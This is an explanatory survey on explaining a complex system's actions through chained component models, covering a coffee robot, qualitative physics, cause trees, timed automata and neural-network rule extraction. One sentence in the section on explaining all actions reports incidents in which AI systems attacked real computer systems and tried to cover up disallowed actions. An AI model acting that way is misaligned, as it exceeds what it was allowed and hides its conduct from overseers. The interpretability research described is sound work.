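# Explaining every action of a complex automated system through models of its components

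## What it means to explain every action

Household robots, flight computers and large neural networks are often too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole. One proposal is to divide such a system into parts, describe each part with a model simple enough for a person to understand, and connect the models in the order in which the parts act. If this works, anyone can pick any action and use the models to see why it happened. Engineers have long explained ordinary machines this way. Researchers in explainable AI try to make the decisions of AI systems understandable, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks. Both groups want similar explanations for systems that nobody programmed line by line.

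### A robot that does not bring the coffee

Suppose someone in a living room asks a home robot for coffee, and the coffee never comes. The robot has three main parts. A task planner turns the request into steps: go to the kitchen, find a person, ask that person to put the cup on the tray, and come back. A navigation module drives the wheels. A person detector searches the camera images for someone who can help, since this robot cannot pick up a cup. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) presents an explanation system built for a real robot much like this one. In one of the paper's scenarios, the coffee failed to arrive because the robot was still on its charger, which disables autonomous navigation.

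A component-level explanation traces the request through the system's components. The planner received "bring coffee" and produced a correct list of steps. The navigation module received the first step while the charger was connected, and it does not drive in that state. The person detector was not involved. The connected charger therefore kept the robot in place, and unplugging it would have solved the problem.

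Other causes would also have left the user without the coffee they wanted. The scenarios that Love and colleagues tested include obstacles in the robot's way, a helper who is in view too briefly for a stable detection, a helper who says no, and a plan that does not do what the user asked. These look much the same to a user on the sofa, but their remedies differ, so it is useful for an explanation to identify the part responsible.

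A *component* is a part of the system with identifiable inputs and outputs, such as the planner, the detector, or a single layer or neuron in a neural network. A *component model* is a simplified description of one component that a person can follow. For the navigation module, it might be a small automaton, which is a diagram of states ("idle", "driving", "blocked", "disabled") and the events that lead from one to another. For the detector, it might be the rule "report a person when a human shape stays in view for two seconds". A *chain* is a series of component models joined as in the real system, so that the output of one is the input of the next.

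*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match those of the thing it models. If the automaton correctly predicts, for 980 of 1,000 commands, whether the robot will drive, its fidelity on the 1,000 commands is 98%. The *unexplained remainder* is the part of the system's behaviour that the chain does not reproduce or account for. Here it includes the robot's responses to the other 20 commands.

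### Same outputs, different mechanism

A high-fidelity model may not work the way the component does. For example, different procedures can compute the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One procedure first computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 when either is true.

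| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures give the same last column but different columns in between. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that an explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* when it gives the same outputs as the system, and *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match those inside the system. For a neural network, they compare the explanation's intermediate values with the network's own, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs.

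The second standard is hard to check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only six hidden neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively for explanations. They found perfect implementations of both candidate algorithms they tried. Both passed a demanding test, in which the researchers changed internal values and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. If each network has a single true internal explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, the XOR result suggests that existing tests cannot always identify it, even in a tiny network.

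Getting the mechanism wrong also matters in real systems. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that this does not follow, because two models can agree almost perfectly and still rely on completely different features. Similarly, if the robot's detector actually responds to movement, the human-shape rule would match it nearly every time in a house where people walk about, but would fail when someone falls asleep in an armchair.

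### One action, most actions, all actions

A robot's owner can ask why it didn't bring something on one occasion, or when it fails to bring things in general. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for neural networks, between explaining why a model made a particular decision and explaining how it solves a whole class of problems. A chain of component models should answer both kinds of question. Running the chain on one request produces a trace of that request, and reading the component models gives the general rules. Correct explanations of many single failures may still not enable the owner to predict the next one.

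Explaining most actions is also far from explaining all of them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* notes that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even at 99%, two of the 200 commands a robot might carry out in a day would be left without a correct explanation.

Those two may well be the ones that somebody asks about, since people rarely ask for an explanation when their coffee arrives as expected. Guided by an earlier user study, Love and colleagues drew up 20 situations that might call for an explanation, and everything had gone normally in only two of them. Fidelity averaged over ordinary operation is therefore weak evidence of fidelity on the actions that people question. The same concern has reached the large AI developers. Incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed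 actions are a tiny fraction of what the models do, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at Anthropic for root-cause analysis after they occurred.

Averages can also hide systematic errors. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has decision boundaries, where a slight change in the input changes the answer. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that two models can have similar overall accuracy and still behave differently near those boundaries. For the coffee robot, a person half hidden behind the kitchen door is an input near a boundary.

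Testing alone cannot show that a chain matches the system on every input. If the two match on all of *n* random trials, the true mismatch rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at that confidence takes about three million trials without a mismatch, and the result holds only for inputs like those tested. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) accept experiments as evidence but warn that unusual inputs may bring out behaviour that the explanation misses. A mathematical derivation is better because it shows why a claim must hold, but it is feasible only for parts that are small or simple enough.

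### Three kinds of system

The difficulty of explaining every action depends a great deal on where the system's parts came from. In a machine assembled from designed modules, such as a car or the coffee robot, engineers chose the boundaries and specified what crosses them, so the documentation already contains much of the explanation. Even so, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of technical systems that explain their own behaviour and found that most approaches remain conceptual. It also notes that explaining a whole technical system differs from explaining an AI model inside it. A user may only need to know that the charger is connected, which doesn't require explaining a model's internal workings.

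Some modules, however, contain a single trained component. The person detector, for example, may be a neural network that takes in images and outputs the positions of people. Its designers specified the inputs and outputs, but training determined how the network gets from one to the other. The component therefore needs its own model, which somebody has to extract from its behaviour or internals.

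Large neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no parts designed for the specific tasks we want to explain. They have layers, but nobody assigned a layer the job of checking grammar or recalling capital cities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such networks as grown, not built. Researchers can read every number in them and rerun any computation exactly, and still not know how the network does what it does. Robots can also be controlled by such networks. Love and colleagues contrast their modular design with "end-to-end" robots, in which one network turns sensor data almost directly into motor signals.

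Two leading teams have recently scaled back their ambitions for understanding these networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components.

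### Near-decomposability

The classic reason to expect that a complex system can be divided into understandable parts comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 within a room and only 1 or 2 through a room's wall. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room nearly evens out within a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Simon generalised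 from such cases that each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough once the rooms have settled.

*On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a method of studying the components approximately in isolation, then combining them through their known interactions to recover what the system does. To choose its next step, for example, the coffee robot's planner needs the message that navigation failed, but no details about each wheel. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) set Simon's idea beside the vision scientist David Marr's design principle that nearly independent modules make a large computation easier to debug and improve.

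Simon wrote that near-decomposability is a strong property, and that how many systems have it depends on how good an approximation one insists on. He thought such systems were common in nature, but allowed that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding. The approximation matters to anyone who wants *every* action explained, because the simplified picture leaves out the weak interactions. For example, the room's average temperature doesn't explain why one particular desk was cold in the first hour.

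Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable is an open question. Merry and colleagues consider a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The wiring suggests no natural boundaries, and its 336 connections allow about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets to search for meaningful parts. The network could still be nearly decomposable, because Simon's criterion concerns the strength of interactions and many of those connections could be weak. Lee and colleagues tested decomposition empirically by dividing classifiers into smaller networks, each responsible for some of the categories, and checking whether the pieces together still agreed with the original near its decision boundaries. Language models largely passed, but vision models often failed, which is a problem for anyone hoping to decompose a person detector.

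### What a full explanation must have

A full explanation has to cover every part of the system, account for how the parts combine, match what the system does, and be small enough for a person to understand. These requirements largely follow Merry and colleagues, who offer a sufficient test for calling a model explainable. They do not claim that a model that fails the test cannot be explained.

Coverage is the most obvious of the four, and partial coverage is easy to oversell. Merry and colleagues caution against figures such as "90% explained" because it is hard to know in advance which parts matter most. If the missing 10% includes the rule about the charger, the coffee failure remains unexplained.

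Explaining each component does not explain how the components combine. Suppose a medical model computes one risk factor from age and another from blood pressure. A reader who understands both calculations still does not know whether the model adds the factors or multiplies them. Likewise, someone may understand the robot's planner and navigation module fully and still not know whether the robot tries again after a failed drive or gives up.

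An explanation has to be accurate about each component as well as the final output, because errors in two component models can cancel out. Gauderis and colleagues formalize this by requiring an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct each component it describes.

People tend to forget the requirement about size. A linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is a standard example of an understandable model. This holds with five inputs. With 10,000, each weight is still readable and the results are still simply added up, but hardly anyone would understand the model. Grouping can help if the inputs fall into sensible groups. Merry and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They explain its 12 predictors one by one, gather them into four clinical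 groups, and then explain how the groups combine.

Keeping an explanation small also conflicts with the other requirements. A complete copy of the robot's software would cover everything with perfect fidelity, but it wouldn't explain anything. Gauderis and colleagues propose looking for the simplest explanation that stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. Someone who wants every action explained has to set that level very high, and the simplest explanation that meets it may still be too complex for a person to read.

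## Dividing a machine into components and modelling each from its design

Engineers can model a designed machine, such as a pump or the coffee robot, from its specifications. They have to decide where to divide it into components, decide which signals it should record, and write a model of each component. Researchers have tried several kinds of component model since the late 1970s, and each has a characteristic weakness.

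### Choosing the boundaries

De Kleer and Brown (1982) divided physical devices into components, such as valves and resistors, and connections, such as pipes and wires. Two quantities usually describe what a connection carries, one that pushes and one that flows. These are pressure and flow rate in a water pipe, voltage and current in a wire, and torque and angular velocity on a rotating shaft. Dividing a device at its connections is convenient because an engineer can measure what passes between the components. A component such as a boiler is itself a device, so an engineer can divide it further in the same way.

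Software can also be divided by purpose. *A Component-oriented Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Kappé, Arbab and Talcott, 2017) describes a crop-surveillance drone in which one component tracks energy, another makes sure the drone photographs each location, and others plan the route and avoid birds of prey. Several of these affect the same physical action, so the designer must specify how their actions combine. The drone can fly north and take a photograph at once. If one component releases the shared antenna while another requests it, the two actions combine into a handover. But the drone can't fly north along its route and south away from a hawk at the same time, so the designer also needs a rule for which takes priority.

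### A worked example: the pressure regulator

A pressure regulator keeps its outlet pressure roughly steady while the supply pressure varies. Fluid flows through a valve to the outlet, which feeds a load. A diaphragm senses the outlet pressure. When that pressure rises, the diaphragm moves against a spring and narrows the valve through a mechanical link.

De Kleer and Brown's models describe only whether each quantity goes up (+), down (−) or stays the same (0) relative to equilibrium. The valve equation in this table is De Kleer and Brown's. The other rows put their verbal account of the regulator into the same form, with *d* standing for "change in".

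| Part | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | dQ = dP + dA | Flow Q rises with the pressure P across the valve and with its open area A |
| Pipes | dP = dS − dO | The pressure across the valve is supply pressure S minus outlet pressure O |
| Load | dO = dQ | More flow raises the outlet pressure |
| Diaphragm | dA = −dO | Higher outlet pressure narrows the valve |

If the supply pressure rises, the outlet pressure must rise too. If the outlet pressure stayed the same, the diaphragm would not move, but the greater pressure across the valve would increase the flow and so raise the outlet pressure, a contradiction. If the outlet pressure fell, the valve would also open wider, and the increased flow would again raise the outlet pressure. Since the outlet pressure rises, the valve narrows, and because the flow still increases, the pressure across the valve must also rise.

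A method that merely searches for consistent values can predict what happens, but De Kleer and Brown note that the only explanation it can provide is that the values are consistent. For a causal explanation, they follow the disturbance from each component to its neighbours. The higher supply pressure increases the pressure across the valve, which increases the flow, which raises the outlet pressure. That pushes the diaphragm, which narrows the valve and restricts the flow, so the outlet pressure rises much less than it otherwise would.

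The signs alone don't show how much less, so the qualitative model is the same for a good regulator and a poor one. Even without the diaphragm, the outlet pressure would get a "+". If we treat each rule as an ordinary equation, and the diaphragm reduces the area by *k* units for each unit of outlet pressure, the outlet pressure rises by dS/(2 + *k*). When the supply rises by 10 units, the outlet rises by 5 without a diaphragm (*k* = 0) and by only 1 with a strong one (*k* = 8).

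Sometimes even the direction of a change is unclear. If the supply pressure rises while someone narrows the valve by hand, the flow might rise, fall or stay the same. De Kleer and Brown's program, ENVISION, then produces several possible behaviours, each with its assumptions. At a minimum, De Kleer and Brown require the real behaviour to be among them. Picking the right one takes further knowledge, such as a reading from a flow meter.

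The valve also needs different rules in different states. When it is fully closed, the flow stays at zero even if the supply pressure changes, so an explanation that used the ordinary rule would be wrong.

### Keeping the whole out of the part

The rules for the valve include nothing about regulating pressure. De Kleer and Brown insisted on this under their *no-function-in-structure* principle, which forbids building assumptions about how the whole device works into a component's model. As a counterexample, they give a light switch with the rule "if the switch is on, current flows". The rule works for the switches in an office but fails for two switches in series, because closing one does nothing while the other is open. A better rule is that current flows if the switch is closed and a voltage drives it.

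The principle lets engineers reuse a model in devices nobody has analysed before. It also helps them explain failures. If the coffee robot's navigation model had the rule "on receiving a destination, drive there", the rule would be correct only when the robot was off its charger, and the model would leave out the condition that explains the missing coffee.

*Automatic generation of explanations* (González-Brambila and Morales, 2007) applied the library idea to chemical plants. Users of its program, AGE, connect pumps, valves, tanks and reactors on a screen. AGE combines the components' qualitative models, works out which variables depend on which, and writes explanations in Spanish from templates. Each component has a list of functions it might perform, but AGE reports a function only if the simulated behaviour fits it. For example, when the streams entering a mixer differ in temperature,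 AGE reports that the mixer is exchanging heat.

The largest test was a plant with 88 units and 638 variables. A standard qualitative simulation of the whole plant had not finished after a day. AGE simulated the units separately, joined the results in stages, and finished in under seven minutes. González-Brambila and Morales found only consistent results when joining models this way, but had not proved that the results are always consistent. Of the 23 students and 9 chemical engineers they asked to rate AGE, 17 students and 6 engineers called it very useful. The questionnaire covered usefulness and clarity, so it is weak evidence that the explanations would be correct for a working plant.

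Joined models can also produce more possible behaviours than anyone can read. *Explanation Structures for Complex Qualitative Behavior Graphs*, by Mallory and Porter, uses the example of a model of glucose and insulin in the human body, which had 188 states and 63 possible behaviours. Their program, Expound, merged neighbouring states that differed only in details the user had not asked about. This left nine states, from which a reader can see that both quantities oscillate and that insulin lags behind glucose. Mallory and Porter proved that, with certain refinements, such merging neither adds nor removes behaviours. Expound then explains events. Its explanation of why insulin peaked, for example, covers what happened before and after the peak.

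A more basic problem is that the parts of a machine may be the wrong units for explaining it. In *Qualitative process theory*, Forbus (1993) recalls trying de Kleer's earlier methods on a ship's steam plant, for a program to train its operators. He modelled a pressure-reducing valve in two weeks, then spent two months mostly failing to model other components. Signs were too crude a description of quantities, because he often had to compare one quantity with several others. Tracing changes through the equations also produced false causal explanations, such as added heat reducing the amount of a substance. And engineers explain steam plants through physical processes, which cross the boundaries between components. Forbus then built his models around processes such as flows and phase changes.

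### Trees of causes

A tree of causes starts from an observable event, such as "vehicle stops", and branches into possible reasons. Each reason has a condition that a program can check against the system's variables, and a sentence to give the user if the condition holds. Reasons further down the tree are more detailed, but a passenger who wants to know why a car stopped doesn't need the physics of its brakes.

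*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a car that must wait at roadworks although the road ahead looks clear. Another car might already be coming through the narrow section, or an ambulance might have registered to pass. Other researchers had already used such trees for autonomous underwater vehicles and, according to Blumreiter and colleagues, found that the explanations helped operators better understand what the vehicles were doing and why.

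Engineers can add a tree to an existing machine with little or no change to its software, but they have to write it by hand and know in advance which events can happen and why. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in weather that nobody anticipated, the tree has no branch for it. The tree is also separate from the control software, so nothing keeps the two consistent.

Blumreiter and colleagues treat the tree as one option within a general scheme called MAB-EX (Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain). The system monitors its own behaviour, detects that something needs explaining, builds an explanation from a model, and puts it in a form that suits the recipient. When the model has no explanation, experts or a learning program can add one later for the next time, but the first occurrence goes unexplained when it happens.

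They also sketch a way to keep explanations closer to the software. Engineers write the controller's behaviour as executable rules and attach a reason to each, such as "entering is disallowed because a priority vehicle is registered". If the same rules run the controller, the explanation comes from the rule that produced the behaviour, although the attached reason can still be wrong.

### Explanations from timed automata

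Engineers often write a formal model of a safety-critical system before building it. One common type is the *timed automaton*, which uses clocks to limit how long the system may stay in a state. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes reusing these automata to generate explanations.

One example is a controller that takes an autonomous car through a junction. It has four states: no crossing nearby, crossing ahead, manoeuvre pending, and on the crossing. As the car approaches, it broadcasts a priority number that increases the longer it waits. If it has the highest priority and no other car's path conflicts with its own, it moves to "manoeuvre pending" after a fixed time and then crosses. It aborts a pending manoeuvre only if another car's priority exceeds its own by a set margin.

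Each transition in the diagram has conditions and may have actions. From these, Schwammberger and Klös list the conditions that can lead to each action. For "abort", the condition is that the other car has much higher priority. An expert then adds that, on the road, this means an emergency vehicle has right of way.

They also remove whatever a particular audience won't need. For a passenger, they drop the internal counters, the priority broadcasts, and the actions of preparing and finishing the manoeuvre, leaving only "start" and "abort". The shorter model can no longer explain the removed actions, so someone who wants every action explained has to keep the full version as well.

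A more serious weakness is that the method describes the system as its designers intended it. Schwammberger and Klös assume that the original automaton covers every possible behaviour and represents each one correctly. Suppose a programmer sets the margin too low, so that the car also gives way to ordinary cars that have waited longer. The explanation would still be that the car gave way to an emergency vehicle. Schwammberger and Klös suggest that a false explanation like this might help an engineer find the bug, but the engineer would first have to notice that it is false. Their paper does not include an implementation of the process.

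### Finding the component behind a violation

An explanation may also have to identify which component allowed something that should never happen. Kappé and colleagues use *soft component automata* for this, in which each transition has an action and a preference. In their drone example, the preference is a number, and lower numbers are better. Each component also has a limit on this number. When the designer joins components, their preferences are added together, and so are their limits. The drone can take any action whose total is within the combined limit.

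Suppose the drone must photograph each location before moving on. The energy component adds 5 for each move, and the photography component adds 2 if the drone leaves without taking the picture. A move therefore totals 5 with the picture taken and 7 without it. The limits are 10 for energy and 1 for photography, which gives a total limit of 11, so the drone can move on too early.

Tightening the photography limit to 0 doesn't help, because the remaining 10 is still enough for the premature move, so the energy limit is suspect. Lowering it to 5 makes the total 6, which allows proper moves and blocks premature ones. In a less technical account of the method, Arbab gives the example of a drone that runs out of energy on its way to the far side of a field and loses altitude. The analysis might trace the failure to the route planner and rule out the component that avoids wildlife.

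The method's result depends on what it treats as adjustable. Kappé and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could also fix the drone by changing the cost assigned to a premature move in the photography component, in which case the energy component is arguably not to blame. The search can also be slow, because in the worst case it has to consider every subset of the components, or about a million subsets for 20 components. Kappé and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare in a well-designed system, but they demonstrate the method on a toy model with two components.

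### Deciding what to record

Even a perfect component model can't explain a past action if nobody recorded the facts that the model's conditions refer to. If the junction controller's log shows only that the car aborted, an engineer can't check whether an ambulance was coming. The log must also record both cars' priorities at that moment.

Engineers can use the component models to identify most of what to record. This includes every variable that appears in a condition, every message that crosses a boundary, and each component's current state, all with times. Blumreiter and colleagues recommend also keeping sensor data and the history of controller commands, and possibly the user's actions and earlier explanations. In their roadworks example, they monitor only the car's lane and whether the controller lets it pass. This is enough to detect that a driver may want an explanation, but the program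 also needs data on oncoming cars and registered priority vehicles to choose the right one.

How long to keep the data depends on when people will ask for an explanation. Beyer and colleagues distinguish between explanations given during an action, shortly after it, and in a later forensic investigation, which may need data from a long period. The record should also identify the software version, since an update can change which explanation is correct.

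### When expected and observed behaviour differ

At the 2026 Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey presented a method for explaining a machine's unexpected behavior. Their paper, *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, starts with two models of the same machine. In its main example, a wind park's controller has a simple model of a turbine with three states: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model has ten states, including one for adjusting its blades.

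The controller orders normal operation, but the wind is too strong and the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The algorithm combines both models with the order, the conditions at the turbine, and the requirement that the two models agree. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, finds a contradiction. The algorithm then removes the turbine's conditions one at a time until the contradiction disappears. Here it removes "wind speed exceeds the threshold", which is the explanation because the turbine would have operated normally without the strong wind.

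The method returned the correct condition in this example and in a second one with autonomous vehicles, but it can only choose from conditions that somebody has written down. If a blade jams and no condition mentions jamming, the method can't give the right explanation. It also relates a simple description of the turbine to a detailed one, not to the turbine itself, so the explanation can be wrong if the detailed description is wrong about the hardware. If removing any one of several sets of conditions would resolve the contradiction, the algorithm uses preset weights to choose one.

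Computing time grew steeply with the detail of the turbine model, from 0.22 seconds with 10 states to 71.52 seconds with 31. Adding more components increased it much less, and ten vehicles with nine states each took 0.60 seconds. This favours many simple components over a few complicated ones, at least in these two examples. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider solving such problems in real time infeasible, and plan to store explanations for problems they expect. Someone would then have to foresee each problem, which is also the main limitation of cause trees.

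### How much of this exists

Beyer and colleagues found that only 24 of the 105 studies they reviewed fit their definition of self-explainability, which requires a system to generate explanations of its behaviour while it runs. Eleven of the 24 are purely conceptual or theoretical. The rest include a proof of concept on a model car and a test in a driving simulator. A smart-home prototype comes closest to a chain of component models. Each of its local explainers covers particular components, and a central program combines their findings.

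The review ranks systems from Level 0, with no explanations, to Level 5, where a system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone who needs to know. None of the working systems gets beyond Level 2, where a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. The literature search ended in April 2025, too early to include the wind-turbine work or HEXAR, the explanation system for a real robot.

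Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard for evaluating such explanations. None of the 24 studies had examined robustness, such as whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Without a shared test, it is hard to compare how many of the same machine's actions a cause tree, an automaton and a qualitative model would explain correctly.

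## Extracting rules from a trained component

For a trained component such as the coffee robot's person detector, engineers have to derive the component model from the network itself. Researchers have worked since the late 1980s on *rule extraction*, which means deriving if-then rules or a decision tree from a trained model. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, such as "is the shape taller than a metre?", and each branch ends in an output.

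In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle classified rule-extraction methods by how much of the network they use. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Decompositional* methods derive rules for its internal units and combine them. *Eclectic* methods mix the two. Researchers still use these categories, for example in *Bern2Edge* (2026), which extracts compact rules for small devices.

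### Growing a tree from queries

The best-known pedagogical algorithm is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). It labels each training example with the network's output, even when that output is wrong, and then grows a decision tree that predicts those labels.

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data because each question divides the examples into smaller groups. When TREPAN chooses a question deep in the tree, it can make more data by generating random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and running the network on them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.

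TREPAN first expands the tree where doing so could most improve its agreement with the network. It scores each node by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. It stops expanding a node once nearly all inputs there produce the same output, and stops expanding the tree when it reaches a set size.

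A question can also take the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?". TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, sometimes raising *m* as well.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units, trained to predict heart disease, predict the party of members of Congress from their votes, and recognise two kinds of DNA sequence. With at most 15 questions per tree, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The trees were also more accurate than conventional trees grown directly from the data. On heart disease, for example, TREPAN's tree was right 81.8% of the time, a conventional tree 71.0%, and the network 84.5%.

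TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it generates inputs. It can therefore produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man in medical data, and waste part of a small tree classifying them.

### Reading a small network unit by unit

A decompositional method starts from the weights. Suppose a network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each 0 or 1. Its hidden unit outputs 1 when 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* − 3 is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If one of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1, the sum is −1. If two are, it is 1, and if all three are, it is 3. The unit therefore outputs 1 when at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1.

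If *h* is the hidden unit's output, suppose the output unit fires when 2*h* − 2*d* − 1 is above 0. This happens only when *h* is 1 and *d* is 0. Substituting the meaning of *h* gives a rule for the whole network: "at least two of *a*, *b*, *c*, and not *d*". Written as plain rules, which join conditions only with "and", this becomes:

- *a* and *b* and not *d*
- *a* and *c* and not *d*
- *b* and *c* and not *d*

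Expressing "at least 10 of 20" as plain rules takes 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20. Craven and Shavlik had found in earlier work that methods limited to plain rules typically produce sets far too complex to understand, which is why TREPAN uses *m*-of-*n* conditions. Such conditions are most useful when the inputs have similar weights. If one input has five times the weight of another, counting inputs doesn't describe the unit.

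The most common unit in modern networks, the ReLU, outputs 0 when its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If the hidden unit above were a ReLU, it would output 1 with two inputs on and 3 with all three on. In the second case the output unit's sum is 6 − 2*d* − 1, which is positive even when *d* is on. The extracted rule, under which *d* always blocks the output, would therefore be wrong when all four inputs are on. That is one of the 16 possible input combinations, so the rule's fidelity would be 94%.

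*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids this error by dividing the inputs into regions within which every unit follows a single linear formula. In the example, the hidden unit outputs 0 when fewer than two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on, and the network doesn't fire. Otherwise *h* is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* − 3, and the output unit's sum is 4*a* + 4*b* + 4*c* − 2*d* − 7. If two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on, this sum is 1 − 2*d*, so the network fires only if *d* is off. If all three are on, it is 5 − 2*d*, so the network always fires. The exact rule is that the network fires if at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on and *d* is off, or if all three are on.

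### Extracting rules through several layers

Substitution becomes slow in deeper networks. DeepRED and its successor REM-D start at the output and replace each condition on one layer with rules about the layer before. If a rule has three conditions and each is replaced by ten rules, there are 1,000 combinations to process. This can happen again at every layer, so the running time grows exponentially.

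Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, present a faster algorithm called ECLAIRE:

1. Run the network on the training inputs, and record the values in every hidden layer and the final prediction.
2. For each hidden layer, grow a tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's values. Each branch is a rule, such as "if unit 7 is above 0.3 and unit 12 is below 0.9, then class A".
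3. For each such rule, grow another tree that predicts from the original inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold together.
4. Turn each branch that ends in "yes" into a rule that leads from the inputs to class A.
5. Pool the rules from all the layers. For a new input, the rules that apply decide by majority vote.

ECLAIRE replaces all of a rule's conditions together, so it doesn't have to combine separate replacements for each one. Its running time grows linearly with the number of layers and, with the tree-growing program used in the experiments, at most cubically with the number of examples.

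ECLAIRE's final rules don't reproduce the network's layer-by-layer computation. They map inputs directly to outputs and are then combined by a vote. High fidelity is therefore evidence only that the rules match the network's behaviour.

### Fidelity and the number of rules

Using a network's hidden layers to extract rules is worthwhile only if it produces better rules than using inputs and outputs alone. The table compares ECLAIRE with C5.0, a standard decision-tree program, fitted to the network's outputs, and with CGXplain, a newer method (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023). Each cell gives fidelity and the average number of rules.

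| Task | Tree from outputs only | ECLAIRE | CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 53.0%, 1 rule | 91.4%, 87 rules | 92.4%, 4 rules |
| Breast cancer: hormone receptor status | 93.0%, 22 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules | 94.7%, 6 rules |
| Breast cancer: tumour type | 89.3%, 13 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.6%, 7 rules |
| MAGIC: gamma rays in telescope signals | 85.4%, 58 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules | 91.5%, 7 rules |

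All the networks were fully connected, with two or three hidden layers. Hemker and colleagues trained their own networks with the same layer sizes, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

The tree fails on XOR because neither relevant input helps by itself. Splitting on either one first leaves the two answers equally common in both branches. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had expected pedagogical methods to do poorly here. But a version of CGXplain that uses only inputs and outputs also reached 92.4%, so the failure came from the tree-growing program.

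On the other three tasks, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points over the simple tree, with two to seven times as many rules. It did worse than the tree at recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet. The network was 95% accurate, but ECLAIRE's 1,219 rules agreed with it only 55.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the tree.

Some high accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. ECLAIRE's 30 rules were right 88.9% of the time on the tumour-type data, but 91.3% of those tumours are of one type, so a single rule that always named that type would be right more often.

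CGXplain produces shorter rule sets because it penalises every extra rule and condition while it searches. It starts with rules extracted from the network's inputs and outputs alone, checks the hidden layers for signs of where those rules disagree with the network, and adds a new rule only if fidelity improves. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE used about 53 times as many rules as CGXplain and about 130 times as many conditions.

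It also gave exactly the same rules each time Hemker and colleagues ran it on the same network, while ECLAIRE gave different ones. Engineers would struggle to trust an explanation that changes when the network stays the same. But a repeatable method could still give the same wrong explanation every time.

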